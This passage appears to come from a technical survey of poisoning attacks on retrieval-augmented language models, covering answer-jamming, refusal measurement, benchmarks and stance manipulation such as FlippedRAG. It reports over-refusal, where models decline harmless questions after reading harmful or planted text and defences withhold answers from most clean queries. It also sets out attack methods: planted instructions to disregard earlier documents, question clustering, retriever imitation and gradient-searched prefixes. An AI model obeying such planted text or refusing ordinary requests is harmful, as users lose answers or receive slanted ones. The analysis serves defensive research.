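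Suo and colleagues point out that the harmful request is not enough by itself, because the model may ignore it and answer the user from the other documents. They therefore surround it with instructions to disregard the earlier material and treat the harmful request as the new question. In the black-box version, the attacker copies the user's question to the front of this text and plants one such text per question.

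Suo and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 with five retrieved documents. They first removed the questions that the system had not answered without the attack, which came to 43% of HotpotQA and 13% of each of the other two collections. These are the black-box success rates on the rest:

| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 69% | 58% |
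| Llama-2-13B | 91% | 63% | 65% |
| Vicuna-7B | 95% | 48% | 45% |
| Vicuna-13B | 93% | 41% | 43% |
| Vicuna-33B | 65% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 69% | 45% |
| Gemini (experimental, December 2024) | 91% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 25% | 25% |

The rates are much higher on HotpotQA than on the other collections, and more than three times as high with GPT-4. On Natural Questions, the planted text reached the prompt for about 95% of the questions, but GPT-4 refused only 27% of those, so retrieval can't explain the lower rate.

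HotpotQA questions may be easier to block because each one draws on several documents. If the planted text displaces even one useful document, the question can become impossible to answer. Suo and colleagues also used the same list of questions for all eight models, although models differ in what they can answer. Some of the refusals might therefore have happened without the attack, particularly on a collection where the system had already failed on 43% of the questions.

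For comparison, Suo and colleagues had GPT-4 write PoisonedRAG-style texts claiming that the information is unavailable. With GPT-4 as the target, these texts worked on 1.6% of HotpotQA questions and 3.6% of Natural Questions items, compared with 79% and 25% for MutedRAG. The difference was much smaller with Llama-2-7B, which refused 75% of the HotpotQA questions and 64% of the Natural Questions items when given the same texts.

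### How many questions one planted text can reach

In the white-box version, the attacker has a copy of the retriever and uses it to group similar questions, so that one text can serve a whole group. The procedure has four steps:

1. It turns every target question into a vector and calculates the similarity of each pair.
2. It takes a question $Q_i$ and groups it with all remaining questions whose similarity to it is at least $\theta$. Suo and colleagues settled on $\theta=0.95$.
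3. It uses the question at the centre of the group as the opening of the planted text, in front of the harmful request.
4. It rewrites this opening to bring the text closer, on average, to all the questions in the group. A language model also scores each draft for readability, so that the search avoids gibberish.

The grouping in the second step is

$$\mathcal{C}_i=\{\,Q_j:\ \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q_i),f_Q(Q_j))\ge\theta\,\}$$

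and a question that has joined one group cannot join another. A lower threshold gives fewer and larger groups, but the questions in them have less in common.

For HotpotQA, grouping the questions reduced the number of planted texts from 4,232 to 785. That reduction alone doesn't show how well the grouping worked, because a text may not be retrieved for every question in its group. Suo and colleagues report the success rate over all targeted questions and over only those whose prompts contained a planted text. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the share of targeted questions for which a planted text was retrieved.

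| Collection | Target questions | Planted texts | Questions reached (approx.) | Reached per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4,232 | 785 | 4,140 | 5.3 |
| Natural Questions | 2,995 | 1,467 | 2,030 | 1.4 |
| MS-MARCO | 6,070 | 2,490 | 2,620 | 1.1 |

So the grouping saved a lot of work only on HotpotQA. On MS-MARCO, each text reached barely more than one question, and more than half of the targets never received a planted text. Each text jammed fewer questions than it reached. With GPT-4, each planted text led to about 4.3 refusals on HotpotQA, 0.6 on Natural Questions and 0.5 on MS-MARCO.

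Suo and colleagues' grouping method gives narrower coverage than a trigger. A Phantom document can affect questions its author never thought of, as long as they contain the trigger name. The grouping method uses questions the attacker already has, and it works only when many of them are nearly alike.

### Does the model refuse because of safety training?

Suo and colleagues present MutedRAG as an attack on safety guardrails. For it to work as they describe, however, the generator must first follow the planted instruction to turn to a new question and then refuse that question because it is harmful, and only the refusal comes from safety training.

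Two tests could separate the effect of the planted instruction from that of safety training. Planting the same instruction with a harmless request would show how often the model abandons the user's question for any new one. If it often did, the attack could deny users an answer without safety training, and the harmful request would mainly determine what they see instead. Planting the harmful request without the instruction would show the effect of safety training alone. Suo and colleagues ran neither test. They varied the number of retrieved documents, the similarity measure, the retriever and the grouping threshold, but always used the same type of planted text. The comparison with PoisonedRAG doesn't separate the effects either, because PoisonedRAG's texts contain neither a harmful request nor an instruction to change the subject.

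Other results suggest that these attacks work largely because models follow instructions in the documents they read. Phantom's command contains nothing harmful, yet the four small models refused 85% to 97% of the Netflix questions after reading it. Suo and colleagues think GPT-4 and Gemini resisted better because they paid more attention to the user's question, which has little to do with how strict their guardrails are. In Li and colleagues' later test, MutedRAG succeeded far less often against GPT-5.2 than against Llama-3-8B. This is more likely because GPT-5.2 ignores the instruction to change the subject than because it has become more willing to explain how to build a bomb.

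TabooRAG provides better evidence for the role of safety training, and it still jammed most questions with GPT-5.2. The attack's made-up risk concerns the user's own question, so the model can refuse without first switching to another question.

### Are models with better safety scores easier to jam?

If safety training makes jamming easier, models that score well on safety tests should be jammed more often. Shafran and colleagues report this pattern after comparing their jamming results with scores on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that measures qualities such as avoiding toxic language, protecting private data and withstanding small changes to the input. Llama-2-7B had the best scores overall and on toxicity, and it was also the easiest to jam.

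The comparison covers only Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Shafran and colleagues left out the 13B models because DecodingTrust had tested compressed versions of them. The Mistral model on DecodingTrust's leaderboard was a different fine-tuned variant from the one in the jamming experiments. Vicuna and Mistral had similar toxicity scores and were about equally hard to jam, so the pattern depends on Llama-2-7B alone.

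Shafran and colleagues also looked at three other benchmarks and concluded that their rankings are not correlated with resistance to jamming. The rankings they quote suggest a somewhat closer link:

- ALERT ranks Llama-2-7B as the safest, followed by Vicuna-7B and Mistral. This is also their order from easiest to hardest to jam.
- SALAD-Bench puts the two Llama-2 models first and Llama-3 next, ahead of Mistral and Vicuna. This is close to the order of vulnerability as well.
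- SafetyBench, in some of its evaluations, ranks Llama-2-7B as less safe than Llama-2-13B and both Vicuna models, which goes against the pattern.

Even the exact match with ALERT is weak evidence, because three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The benchmarks also cover largely the same few models, so they don't confirm the result independently.

The planted-instruction experiments also test the link. The command to refuse on grounds of possible harm jammed 80% of Natural Questions items with Llama-2-7B and 82% with Vicuna-7B (both with Contriever), but it rarely worked on Mistral. Vicuna and Mistral had similar toxicity scores, so those scores cannot explain the difference between them. Mistral usually obeyed the command to say it didn't know, so it does not ignore commands in general.

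Shafran and colleagues also mention that the 405B version of Llama-3.1 was more vulnerable than the 70B version, and suggest that the 405B version may have had stronger safety training. But the blockers in this test were made for other models, and jammed only 2% to 7% of questions on the 405B version and 0% to 5% on the 70B version.

A model can also get a good safety score for reasons unrelated to safety. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested how well eleven models could extract and summarise information from documents. Gemma-7B refused 22.2% of the time, while the other ten refused at most 4.7% of the time. An and colleagues attribute Gemma's refusals to its poor performance on the task and warn that they make the model look safer than it is. Poor performance may also help explain why Gemma-7B refused so many of Phantom's questions before any attack. It doesn't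 explain why Llama-2-7B was vulnerable, since that model refused only 0.2% of the time in the same test.

### Harmful documents with no command in them

A more direct test of safety training is to show a model harmful text that contains no instruction and ask it a harmless question. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built the RAGRefuse test set for this purpose. It combines questions with three, five or seven retrieved texts, some or all of which may be harmful. In one example, a user asks about the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain, and one of the retrieved texts is about a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

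Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of all the harmless questions in the test, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. The Llama model refused more often as the amount of harmful text grew. Placing one harmful text between two harmless ones doubled its refusal rate, and extending the pattern from three texts to seven added about 20% to 25% more refusals. It refused most often on chemistry, followed by medicine and law, and least often on cybersecurity and miscellaneous topics.

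These refusals occurred without a planted command, so they are better evidence for the role of safety training than MutedRAG's results. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the supplied texts, so when harmful texts replaced useful ones, the models may have declined because they lacked the information. The judge model was instructed to group replies into answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, with no category for missing information, so the results can't separate refusals caused by safety training from those caused by missing information.

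Maskey and colleagues also changed the Llama model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply, to resemble those from harmless questions it had answered. This cut its refusal rate from 53.4% to 4.3%. The judge counted any attempt to respond as an answer, even an inaccurate or irrelevant one, so the drop does not prove that the model had the information all along.

The two models responded differently to the same questions and texts, so missing information alone did not force a refusal. Qwen may have been less sensitive to harmful content, or more likely to answer from memory despite the prompt. Either difference would mean that an attacker's document could work well against one model and hardly at all against another.

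Retrieved text can also weaken refusals. An and colleagues found that models were more likely to answer harmful questions when given documents, even safe ones. A single document could change the behaviour significantly, and longer contexts increased the effect. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) notes that 94.7% of the documents in that study were safe, so the few harmful ones could not account for the much larger rise in unsafe answers. It tests harmful documents and long contexts separately, because either might change how a model responds. Safety scores measured without retrieved documents may therefore not reliably predict how often a model will refuse when it has them.

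## When does a refusal count as a successful attack?

Language models refuse some questions even when there is no attacker, so researchers measuring jamming have to work out which refusals the planted document caused. They also have to decide what counts as a refusal, which is difficult because models decline in many different ways and some replies only partly answer the question. Studies handle these issues differently, which explains some of the disagreement between published success rates.

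### Counting only the answers that were lost

Suppose an attacker targets 100 questions. With a clean knowledge base, the system answers 80 of them and declines 20. After the poisoning, it declines those 20 and 40 more, so the raw refusal rate is 60%. But the attack caused only the 40 new refusals, so the jamming rate is 40 out of the 80 questions the system originally answered, or 50%.

If $A$ is the set of questions the system answers from the clean knowledge base and $A'$ the set it answers from the poisoned one, the jamming rate is

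$$J=\frac{|A\setminus A'|}{|A|}$$

where $A\setminus A'$ contains the questions in $A$ that are missing from $A'$. Shafran and colleagues, Suo and colleagues and Li and colleagues all use this denominator.

The raw refusal rate $r$ mixes the attack with the system's ordinary behaviour. If $c$ is the share of questions refused before the attack, and the system goes on refusing all of them, then

$$r=c+(1-c)\,J$$

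An attack with no effect therefore has a raw rate of $c$. The table applies the formula to Suo and colleagues' GPT-4 results for MutedRAG and for the PoisonedRAG-style texts that only say the information is unavailable.

| Collection | Refused before the attack | MutedRAG: jamming rate | MutedRAG: raw rate | PoisonedRAG-style: jamming rate | PoisonedRAG-style: raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
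| HotpotQA | 43% | 79% | 88% | 2% | 44% |
| Natural Questions | 13% | 25% | 35% | 4% | 16% |
| MS-MARCO | 13% | 25% | 34% | 2% | 15% |

The PoisonedRAG-style texts blocked almost nothing on HotpotQA, but their raw rate there (44%) would make them look more effective than MutedRAG on Natural Questions (35%). Li and colleagues found in their own experiments that leaving out the filter inflated the success rate on all three collections.

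The filter works only if the clean run uses the same model as the attack, which Suo and colleagues' shared list of questions could not ensure. Chance can also distort the rate, because a model may answer a question once and decline it the next time with nothing changed, and the formula counts each such refusal as a successful attack. Running the clean system twice would show how often this happens. Li and colleagues guard against part of the problem by counting a refusal as a success only if the retriever selected the planted document.

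Another choice is whether the refusal rate should include questions whose prompts never contained a planted text. In the white-box version of MutedRAG on MS-MARCO, GPT-4 refused 18.7% of all targeted questions, but 43.4% of those whose prompts contained a planted text. The first rate measures the whole attack, including whether the planted text gets into the prompt, while the second measures only how the model responds once it does. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

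A higher jamming rate doesn't always mean that users lose more answers. In one of Shafran and colleagues' settings, Llama-3.1 lost 36 of 49 answers (a jamming rate of 73%), while Llama-2-7B lost 52 of 76 (68%).

### Three ways to recognise a refusal

The simplest method is string matching, which searches each reply for a fixed phrase such as "I don't know". It catches many refusals, because operators often instruct the model to use that phrase when the documents lack the answer, but it misses refusals that are worded differently. For example, when asked how many seasons of the series *Goliath* are on Amazon, Llama-2-7B generated a long, apologetic reply stating that the documents did not mention the number, but the reply did not contain the phrase.

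Measuring instead whether the reply is closer in meaning to a refusal or to the original answer can misclassify refusals. In Shafran and colleagues' test, the *Goliath* reply was a refusal, but its similarity score was 0.78 against the normal answer and only 0.34 against the target refusal. This is probably because embedding models mostly capture what a text is about. A long refusal about a television series has more in common with an answer about that series than with a short, general statement that information is lacking.

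Across all the models and target refusals, the scores of jammed and unjammed replies overlapped so much that neither similarity, nor any weighted sum of the two, separated them reliably. The scores are still good enough for the attacker's search, which only ranks replies, but a researcher needs to decide whether each reply was jammed.

Most studies of jamming use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the question, the reply and a few labelled examples, and asked whether the reply answered the question. They told it to count a reply as an answer even if it was wrong or came with a warning that the answering model could not confirm it. They checked more than a hundred of its decisions by hand and agreed with over 90%.

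Shafran and colleagues published two of the judge's mistakes. One reply named Johann Sebastian Bach as the greatest English composer of the Baroque period. The judge labelled it a refusal, but it is an answer, though a wrong one because Bach was German. Another reply began with "I don't know" but then named two singers who had performed the song in question. The judge labelled this an answer, while the human reader did not. A user who wanted to know who sang the song might still have found the names useful. To catch such cases, they combined the judge with string matching.

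Mistaking real answers for refusals matters most when the measured jamming rate is low. If a judge wrongly labelled 10% of real answers as refusals, a harmless document would appear to jam 10% of questions. Shafran and colleagues' judge must usually have done better than that, because they measured rates of 0% for some blockers moved to another model. Even so, differences of a few points between such low rates mean little.

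*UniC-RAG* (2025), a study of attacks on many questions at once, uses Shafran and colleagues' method, including its rules, to decide whether the system has refused to answer a question. In RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues use a narrower test, in which GPT-4o-mini decides whether the reply matches the target answer "I don't know".

### Unhelpful replies that these rates miss

Shafran and colleagues' judge doesn't count hedged answers as refusals, so an attack that made a system add doubts to everything it wrote would have a jamming rate of zero. This rule is sensible if the goal is refusal, but a user who reads that the sources are unreliable may ignore the answer anyway.

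Omitting evasive replies leaves a bigger gap in the count. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, whose attack makes a system discuss a question without answering it, count evasions and explicit refusals separately. When they also ran their adapted version of the word-by-word search with Llama-2-7B, it produced evasive replies to 54% of questions and explicit refusals to 11% on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA the figures were 30% and 35%. Counting only explicit refusals would make the attack look about three times as effective on HotpotQA as on Natural Questions, although the two kinds of failure together came to 65% on both.

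RAG Security Bench reports correct answers as well as refusals, and its results show a similar gap. Before the attack, the system answered 99% of the Natural Questions items correctly. With blockers made by the search, it answered 29% correctly and gave the target refusal to 59%. The remaining 12% of replies were neither, so accuracy fell by 70 points while the attack's official success rate was 59%.

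Jamming can go entirely unnoticed in studies of wrong-answer attacks, because a system that refuses to answer never repeats the attacker's false claim. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests defences for a system that answers questions about building rules. One defence withholds an answer whenever a checking model cannot confirm a sentence from the evidence cited for it. In several tests the attack success rate fell to zero. But the system withheld its answer on 76% of all queries, and on 73% of those about clean records. Such defences can help an attacker who wants to stop the system from answering. In one group of tests, the full set of defences cut the strict success rate from 15.7% to zero but raised the study's measure of disruption from 52.8% to 88.4%.

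Multiple-choice tests have the same limitation. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1, with deliberately damaged documents. One of its measures counts only questions that could be answered from clean documents, which is close to the denominator used for jamming. Documents that asserted false answers overturned the answers to 25% to 72% of these questions, while number errors and uninformative filler overturned less than 10%.

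The scores don't show that unhelpful documents do little harm. Llama 3.1 8B got 42% of the questions right with no documents and 89% to 97% with the filler, so most of the filler must still have revealed the answer. The scoring also extracts a letter from A to D from each reply and has no category for refusals, so an attack that made the model refuse would be hard to distinguish from one that made it answer wrongly.

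### When refusing is the right response

Some refusals after poisoning may be good behaviour. Suppose one document names a hotel's owner and another claims that the ownership is disputed. A careful assistant might report the conflict or decline to name an owner, and an operator might well prefer that to a confident guess. The attacker has still blocked the answer, so it is fair to count the attack as a success, though calling the reply a fault in the model is harder to justify.

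A refusal when the correct answer is in the prompt is a different failure from a refusal when planted texts have pushed out every useful document. In the second case, the standard instruction to say "I don't know" if the documents lack the answer requires the model to refuse. Shafran and colleagues' judge cannot distinguish the two cases because it receives only the question and the reply. It would also need the retrieved documents, to check whether any of them still supported an answer.

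*SafeRAG* (2025), a Chinese test set built from news texts, partly addresses this problem by ensuring that the collection always contains an answer. It provides each question with "golden contexts", documents known to contain the answer, and adds the attack texts to them. One of its four attack tasks, "white denial of service" (WDoS), is the source of the WDoS safety warnings in Li and colleagues' comparison.

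SafeRAG also covers unhelpful answers that are not refusals. For the "silver noise" task, its developers split the useful documents into single statements and picked the one most relevant to the question. They had a DeepSeek model write ten texts around it, then selected eight by hand. All eight agree with the original statement, so nothing in them is false. But they may displace documents in the prompt that contain the rest of the answer, and the system may then give one correct point and leave out the others. That reply would count as a normal answer when calculating a jamming rate.

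The test set is small, however. Mu and colleagues list 100 test pairs from five domains, all in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues add that SafeRAG does not thoroughly evaluate other researchers' published poisoning methods, so they built their own benchmark to do this.

### What RAG Security Bench measured

Zhang and colleagues compared attacks under the same conditions. Their default system uses Contriever as the retriever, ranks documents by cosine similarity and passes the top five to GPT-4o-mini. They prompt the model to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation, which leaves little room for hedging. For each type of attack and each collection, they drew 500 questions, removed those for which the unpoisoned system already gave the attacker's target answer, and took 100 of the rest. They ran every test five times and averaged the results.

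They used five collections: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, SQuAD (questions crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). They also made enlarged versions of each. The medium version adds five documents for every target question, all supporting the correct answer, and the large version adds 30.

The table shows success rates for the three ways of making a blocker, first in the original collection and then in the medium enlargement.

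| Collection | Planted instruction | Text by another model | Word-by-word search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 85% → 3% | 87% → 5% | 59% → 1% |
| HotpotQA | 100% → 0% | 95% → 10% | 69% → 0% |
| MS-MARCO | 68% → 0% | 62% → 1% | 35% → 2% |
| SQuAD | 100% → 0% | 99% → 13% | 80% → 0% |
| BoolQ | 80% → 0% | 71% → 0% | 51% → 3% |

In the large enlargement, no blocker method had a success rate above 5%. Attacks that plant a wrong answer also succeeded less often, but the drop varied more between methods. The most resilient attack, which rewrites the false claim to read like reference material, still succeeded on 50% of Natural Questions items in the medium enlargement.

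Adding five documents per question is probably a less practical cure for jamming than it looks. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the documents for the questions under attack, and they put the question at the front of each one, which is the same technique that gets a blocker retrieved. Real knowledge bases seldom contain five documents that open with a user's exact words, except perhaps in a long list of frequently asked questions.

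The benchmark's retrieval score, F1, combines the share of the five places that planted texts occupy with the share of planted texts that get in. With one planted text per question, it could not exceed 0.33. Some blocker methods scored at or near 1, which implies five planted texts per question. If so, blockers filled about four of the five places on Natural Questions. In the medium enlargement, blockers written by another model filled 1.3 places on average, and those from the other two methods filled less than half a place.

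The rates in the original collections are high because hardly any genuine text was left in the prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that, even without an attack, the search retrieves only one document with the correct answer for most Natural Questions items. If the blockers pushed that document out, "I don't know" was the correct reply. The rates in the enlarged collections are low largely because blockers never reached the model.

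Retrieval alone doesn't explain how often the system refuses. On the enlarged HotpotQA, texts written by another model made up about two of the five retrieved documents on average, yet the system refused only 10% of questions. GPT-4o-mini evidently answered most of the time when the other documents stated the answer plainly.

### Why Phantom scored zero

The benchmark's results differ most strikingly from earlier work for Phantom, the attack that ties a planted document to a name. Chaudhari and colleagues reported refusal rates of 67% to 100% on four small models, but in RAG Security Bench, Phantom's success rate was 0% on every collection.

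The similarity measure caused the low rates. When Zhang and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, Phantom's rate rose to 97% on each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. BadRAG's rate rose from 35% to 81% on Natural Questions and from 6% to 72% on MS-MARCO. Phantom's retrieval score on Natural Questions went from 0 to 0.95, so its planted texts had not reached the prompt under cosine similarity.

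Cosine similarity does not protect against planted documents in general. On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Suo and colleagues measured a rate of 94.7% for MutedRAG with the dot product and 99.9% with cosine similarity. MutedRAG copies the user's question, and the copy scores well under either measure. Phantom instead uses a string found by search, which seems to depend on the extra freedom the dot product gives.

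The 97% also does not exactly confirm Chaudhari and colleagues' figures, which come from planting one document and counting every refusal. Zhang and colleagues seem to have planted five, and they screened out questions that the clean system already declined. During screening, they noticed that adding a trigger to a question often made GPT-4o-mini reply "I don't know" even without poisoning, perhaps because the added word made the question odd. Without that screening, refusals caused by the trigger alone would count as successful attacks.

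The third trigger attack in the benchmark, AgentPoison, reached 99% on Natural Questions even with cosine similarity. Its attacker has an easier task because AgentPoison searches for whatever trigger string works best, whereas BadRAG and Phantom start from a fixed trigger, such as a company's name. But the attack succeeds only if users' questions contain the string it finds, and they are far less likely to contain that than a company name like Netflix.

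### Comparing rates across studies

The same two methods produced very different results on Natural Questions across the studies in this table, even though all the studies used Contriever and passed five documents to the generator.

| Study | Generator | Planted texts per question | Text by another model | Word-by-word search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues | Six open models, 2023–24 | 1 | 8–53% | 34–73% |
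| Suo and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 1 | 64% | not tested |
| Suo and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1 | 4% | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 5 (implied) | 87% | 59% |
| Zhang and colleagues, medium enlargement | GPT-4o-mini | 5 (implied) | 5% | 1% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 1 | not comparable | 22% |

The number of planted texts probably explains much of the gap between 4% and 87% for texts written by another model. With one planted text, GPT-4 still had four genuine documents to work from. The search also had a lower rate with a single blocker, reaching 30% on GPT-4o mini in Shafran and colleagues' ten-question test, compared with 59% in the benchmark.

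Results also depend on the generator, as the two rows for Suo and colleagues show. Zhang and colleagues tested ten newer models on Natural Questions and found all of them vulnerable to poisoning, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted it markedly better than the rest, especially when the attack aimed to produce a wrong answer.

Two of the studies tested Llama-2-7B and got different results. Suo and colleagues measured 64%, while Shafran and colleagues measured 30% to 47% with the same kind of text, depending on the target refusal. The two studies used different prompts and target refusals, and Suo and colleagues' shared question list may also have raised their figure.

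The success rate also depends on which model writes the planted text. Zhang and colleagues tested this only for wrong answers, using PoisonedRAG. When GPT-4.1 wrote the texts instead of GPT-4o-mini, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 62% to 84%. They used GPT-4o-mini to write the texts for the benchmark mainly because of cost. They estimated that one attack on one collection would cost $10 with GPT-4o-mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4. The benchmark may therefore understate the success rates of methods that need a model to write the planted text.

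Success rates also vary with the retriever. Suo and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked on 95% of HotpotQA questions with Contriever, 77% with ANCE, and 64% with a version of Contriever further trained on MS-MARCO. All three rates are high, but the spread is wider than many of the improvements researchers report of one attack over another.

Most of these experiments send the system one isolated question in exactly the words the attacker expected. Zhang and colleagues also simulated five-turn conversations, in which the system rewrites the user's last message into a complete question before it searches. Poisoning was less effective there, probably because the rewritten question matched the planted text less closely. Attacks also did worse against FLARE, a design that first drafts an answer from the model's own knowledge and retrieves documents only if the model has low confidence in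 the draft. A jamming rate from a single-question test therefore probably overstates the risk for an assistant that rewrites questions or often skips retrieval.

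## How can planted documents change the side an answer takes?

On a contested question, the knowledge base often already contains arguments for both sides, so an attacker may not need to invent any and can simply control which ones reach the generator. If the retriever passes on three documents that all support the same side, the answer will probably support it too, because the generator's task is to answer from the documents in the prompt.

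In an example from the FlippedRAG experiments, a user asked whether schools should use corporal punishment. Before the attack, the system's answer strongly opposed it. Chen and colleagues then moved documents defending corporal punishment up the ranking by adding only a few words to the front of each, and the new answer supported it. The documents were already in the knowledge base before the attack.

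Attacking a contested question is easier than planting a falsehood in one respect, because there is no correct answer for other documents to state. But an answer about abortion or taxation usually weighs several arguments, so an attacker who controls one of three retrieved documents may only add a paragraph to it. Attacks on stance therefore usually alter several documents.

### Sentiment about a named target

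Earlier attacks aimed to change the tone of answers about a person or brand. In Phantom's biased-opinion attack, the planted document contains a command to describe the target in negative terms. BadRAG relies less on the generator following commands. Chen and colleagues classify it as an attack on the model's reasoning, because the planted passages supply unfavourable material from which the generator infers a conclusion.

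Both attacks need white-box access to the retriever and depend on trigger words in the question. Trigger words suit an attacker who wants to damage a company, since most questions about the company will mention its name. To change an answer's stance on a topic such as corporate tax, the attacker needs enough documents arguing for the new stance to outweigh those arguing against it.

### A 2024 attack with uneven results

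Researchers at Wuhan University developed most of the attacks on stance described here. The earliest appears in *Black-Box Opinion Manipulation Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which uses topics from ProCon.org, a website that presents arguments on both sides of public controversies. The collection covers more than 80 topics with about 30 passages each, and every passage takes one side.

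The attacker can query the system without limit and alter documents, but knows nothing about the retriever or the generator. For each topic, the attacker adds a short machine-generated prefix to every passage on the chosen side, which would be about 15 passages if the two sides were equally represented. The prefix makes the retriever score the passage as more relevant to the question. The experiments used coCondenser as the retriever, which passed three passages to the generator, either Llama-3-8B or Qwen1.5-14B.

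A classifier scored each answer 0 for against, 1 for neutral and 2 for in favour. The main result is the average stance variation (ASV), the mean change in this score towards the attacker's side. The table shows ASV by theme, next to Chen and colleagues' later results with FlippedRAG, averaged here over three generators and both directions.

| Theme | Attacker's side among the top three, 2024 | ASV 2024, Qwen1.5-14B | ASV 2024, Llama-3-8B | ASV, FlippedRAG |
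|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 48% → 57% | −0.17 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Education | 28% → 39% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Society | 39% → 56% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Health | 33% → 44% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

In 2024, government topics were the hardest to manipulate, and Qwen's answers on them moved slightly away from the attacker's side. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers may have fine-tuned the models on material about government. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the attack changed less of what the generator read on these topics. The attack on the ranking succeeded 17% of the time on government topics, compared with 50% on society and health. The attacker's side already held nearly half of the top three results on government topics, and its share rose by only 9 points, compared with 11 to 17 on the other themes.

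FlippedRAG found the opposite order, with answers on government topics shifting the most. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the retriever as well, because its rankings were easier to manipulate on government and education topics. The samples are also small. The 2024 figures are consistent with about a dozen answers per theme, and the FlippedRAG percentages imply between 6 and 13 topics per theme. Neither experiment is good evidence that one subject is inherently safer than another.

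### Imitating a hidden retriever

To write an effective prefix, the attacker needs to know what the retriever considers relevant. A white-box attacker can calculate this. The Wuhan researchers instead train a copy of the retriever from what the system reveals in its answers. FlippedRAG does this in four steps:

1. The attacker asks the system a range of questions and, with each, asks it to copy out the passages it has retrieved.
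2. The returned passages become examples of relevant documents. For irrelevant ones, the attacker uses passages from lower in the same list and others sampled from sources that anyone can read.
3. The attacker trains a small public ranking model to score the relevant examples above the irrelevant ones.
4. Because the attacker has full access to this copy, they can use its gradients to write a prefix for each chosen document.

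In the second step, some of the irrelevant examples are documents that the attacker's untrained model ranks highly, so the training concentrates on cases where that model's rankings may differ from the target's.

If $R(q,d)$ is the copy's relevance score, $d_+$ a relevant document, $d_-$ an irrelevant one and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of training pairs, the training minimises

$$L=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{(d_+,d_-)\in\mathcal{T}}\log\frac{R(q,d_+)}{R(q,d_+)+\sum R(q,d_-)}$$

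The fraction approaches 1 when the relevant document gets nearly all of the score. The attacker then searches for a prefix $p$ of about 15 tokens that maximises

$$R(q,p)+\lambda_1\log P(p)+\lambda_2F(d,p)$$

where $P(p)$ is the probability a language model gives the prefix, $F(d,p)$ measures how naturally the prefix and the document $d$ go together, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each. The last two terms keep the prefix from turning into gibberish.

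The method works only if the system will copy out its sources. In a pilot test in March 2025, Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT with web search did this, and the copied text matched the linked web pages exactly. They ran their attacks on systems they had built themselves, not on ChatGPT.

After training, the copy and the real retriever agreed on 57% to 63% of the top ten documents, depending on the retriever. Chen and colleagues don't report the overlap before training, so we can't tell from these figures how much the copy learned. The table gives a more informative comparison of the attacks. It lists the ASV with Llama-3-8B as the generator, first for attacks aiming at support and then for those aiming at opposition.

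| Retriever | Untrained public model | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.50 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Co-Condenser | 0.20 / 0.07 | 0.30 / 0.27 |
| ANCE | 0.43 / 0.20 | 0.47 / 0.37 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.33 |

Imitation improved every result, raising the average from 0.24 to 0.43. But the untrained model, which anyone can download, already produced more than half of the full effect. An operator who stops the system from copying out its sources would therefore weaken the attack but not prevent it.

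### What FlippedRAG achieved

Chen and colleagues tested 30 topics from ProCon.org, using a knowledge base of about 500,000 documents, most of them unrelated passages from MS-MARCO. They altered between three and ten documents, and the retriever again passed three to the generator. The generators were Llama-3-8B, Mixtral 8x7B and Vicuna-13B, all from 2023 or 2024.

Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer moves at all towards the attacker's side, even if only from against to neutral. By that standard, FlippedRAG succeeded on 30% to 57% of topics, depending on the retriever, the generator and the direction. The average stance variation (ASV) ranged from 0.23 to 0.70. When they put the same questions to a clean system twice, 7% to 10% of the answers still moved in the chosen direction, with an ASV between −0.03 and 0.07, so most of the measured shift is probably due to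 the attack.

The most recent retriever in the test, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, was harder to manipulate. FlippedRAG raised the attacker's share of its top three results by 11 to 16 percentage points, compared with 37 points for Contriever, and the stance shifts were about half as large.

The effect grew with the number of altered documents, but more slowly after the third, when the attacker's documents could already fill the prompt. In a separate test, the attack weakened only slightly as the knowledge base grew from 2,000 documents to 100,000.

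PoisonedRAG, which Chen and colleagues adapted to write one-sided texts instead of false ones, was more effective than FlippedRAG. It reached an ASV of 0.76 for support and 0.83 for opposition, against 0.70 in both directions for FlippedRAG. PoisonedRAG copies the question to the front of each text and doesn't need to imitate the retriever. The main argument for FlippedRAG is that it is harder to detect, because a filter can easily spot a document that repeats a user's question.

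The published success rates are inconsistent. For the attack that pushes answers toward support, tested with Contriever and Llama-3-8B, Chen and colleagues report 53% in two tables and 63% in others. PoisonedRAG's rate was 57%, so the attack did better than PoisonedRAG in this direction only if 63% is the correct figure.

### One set of edits for many questions

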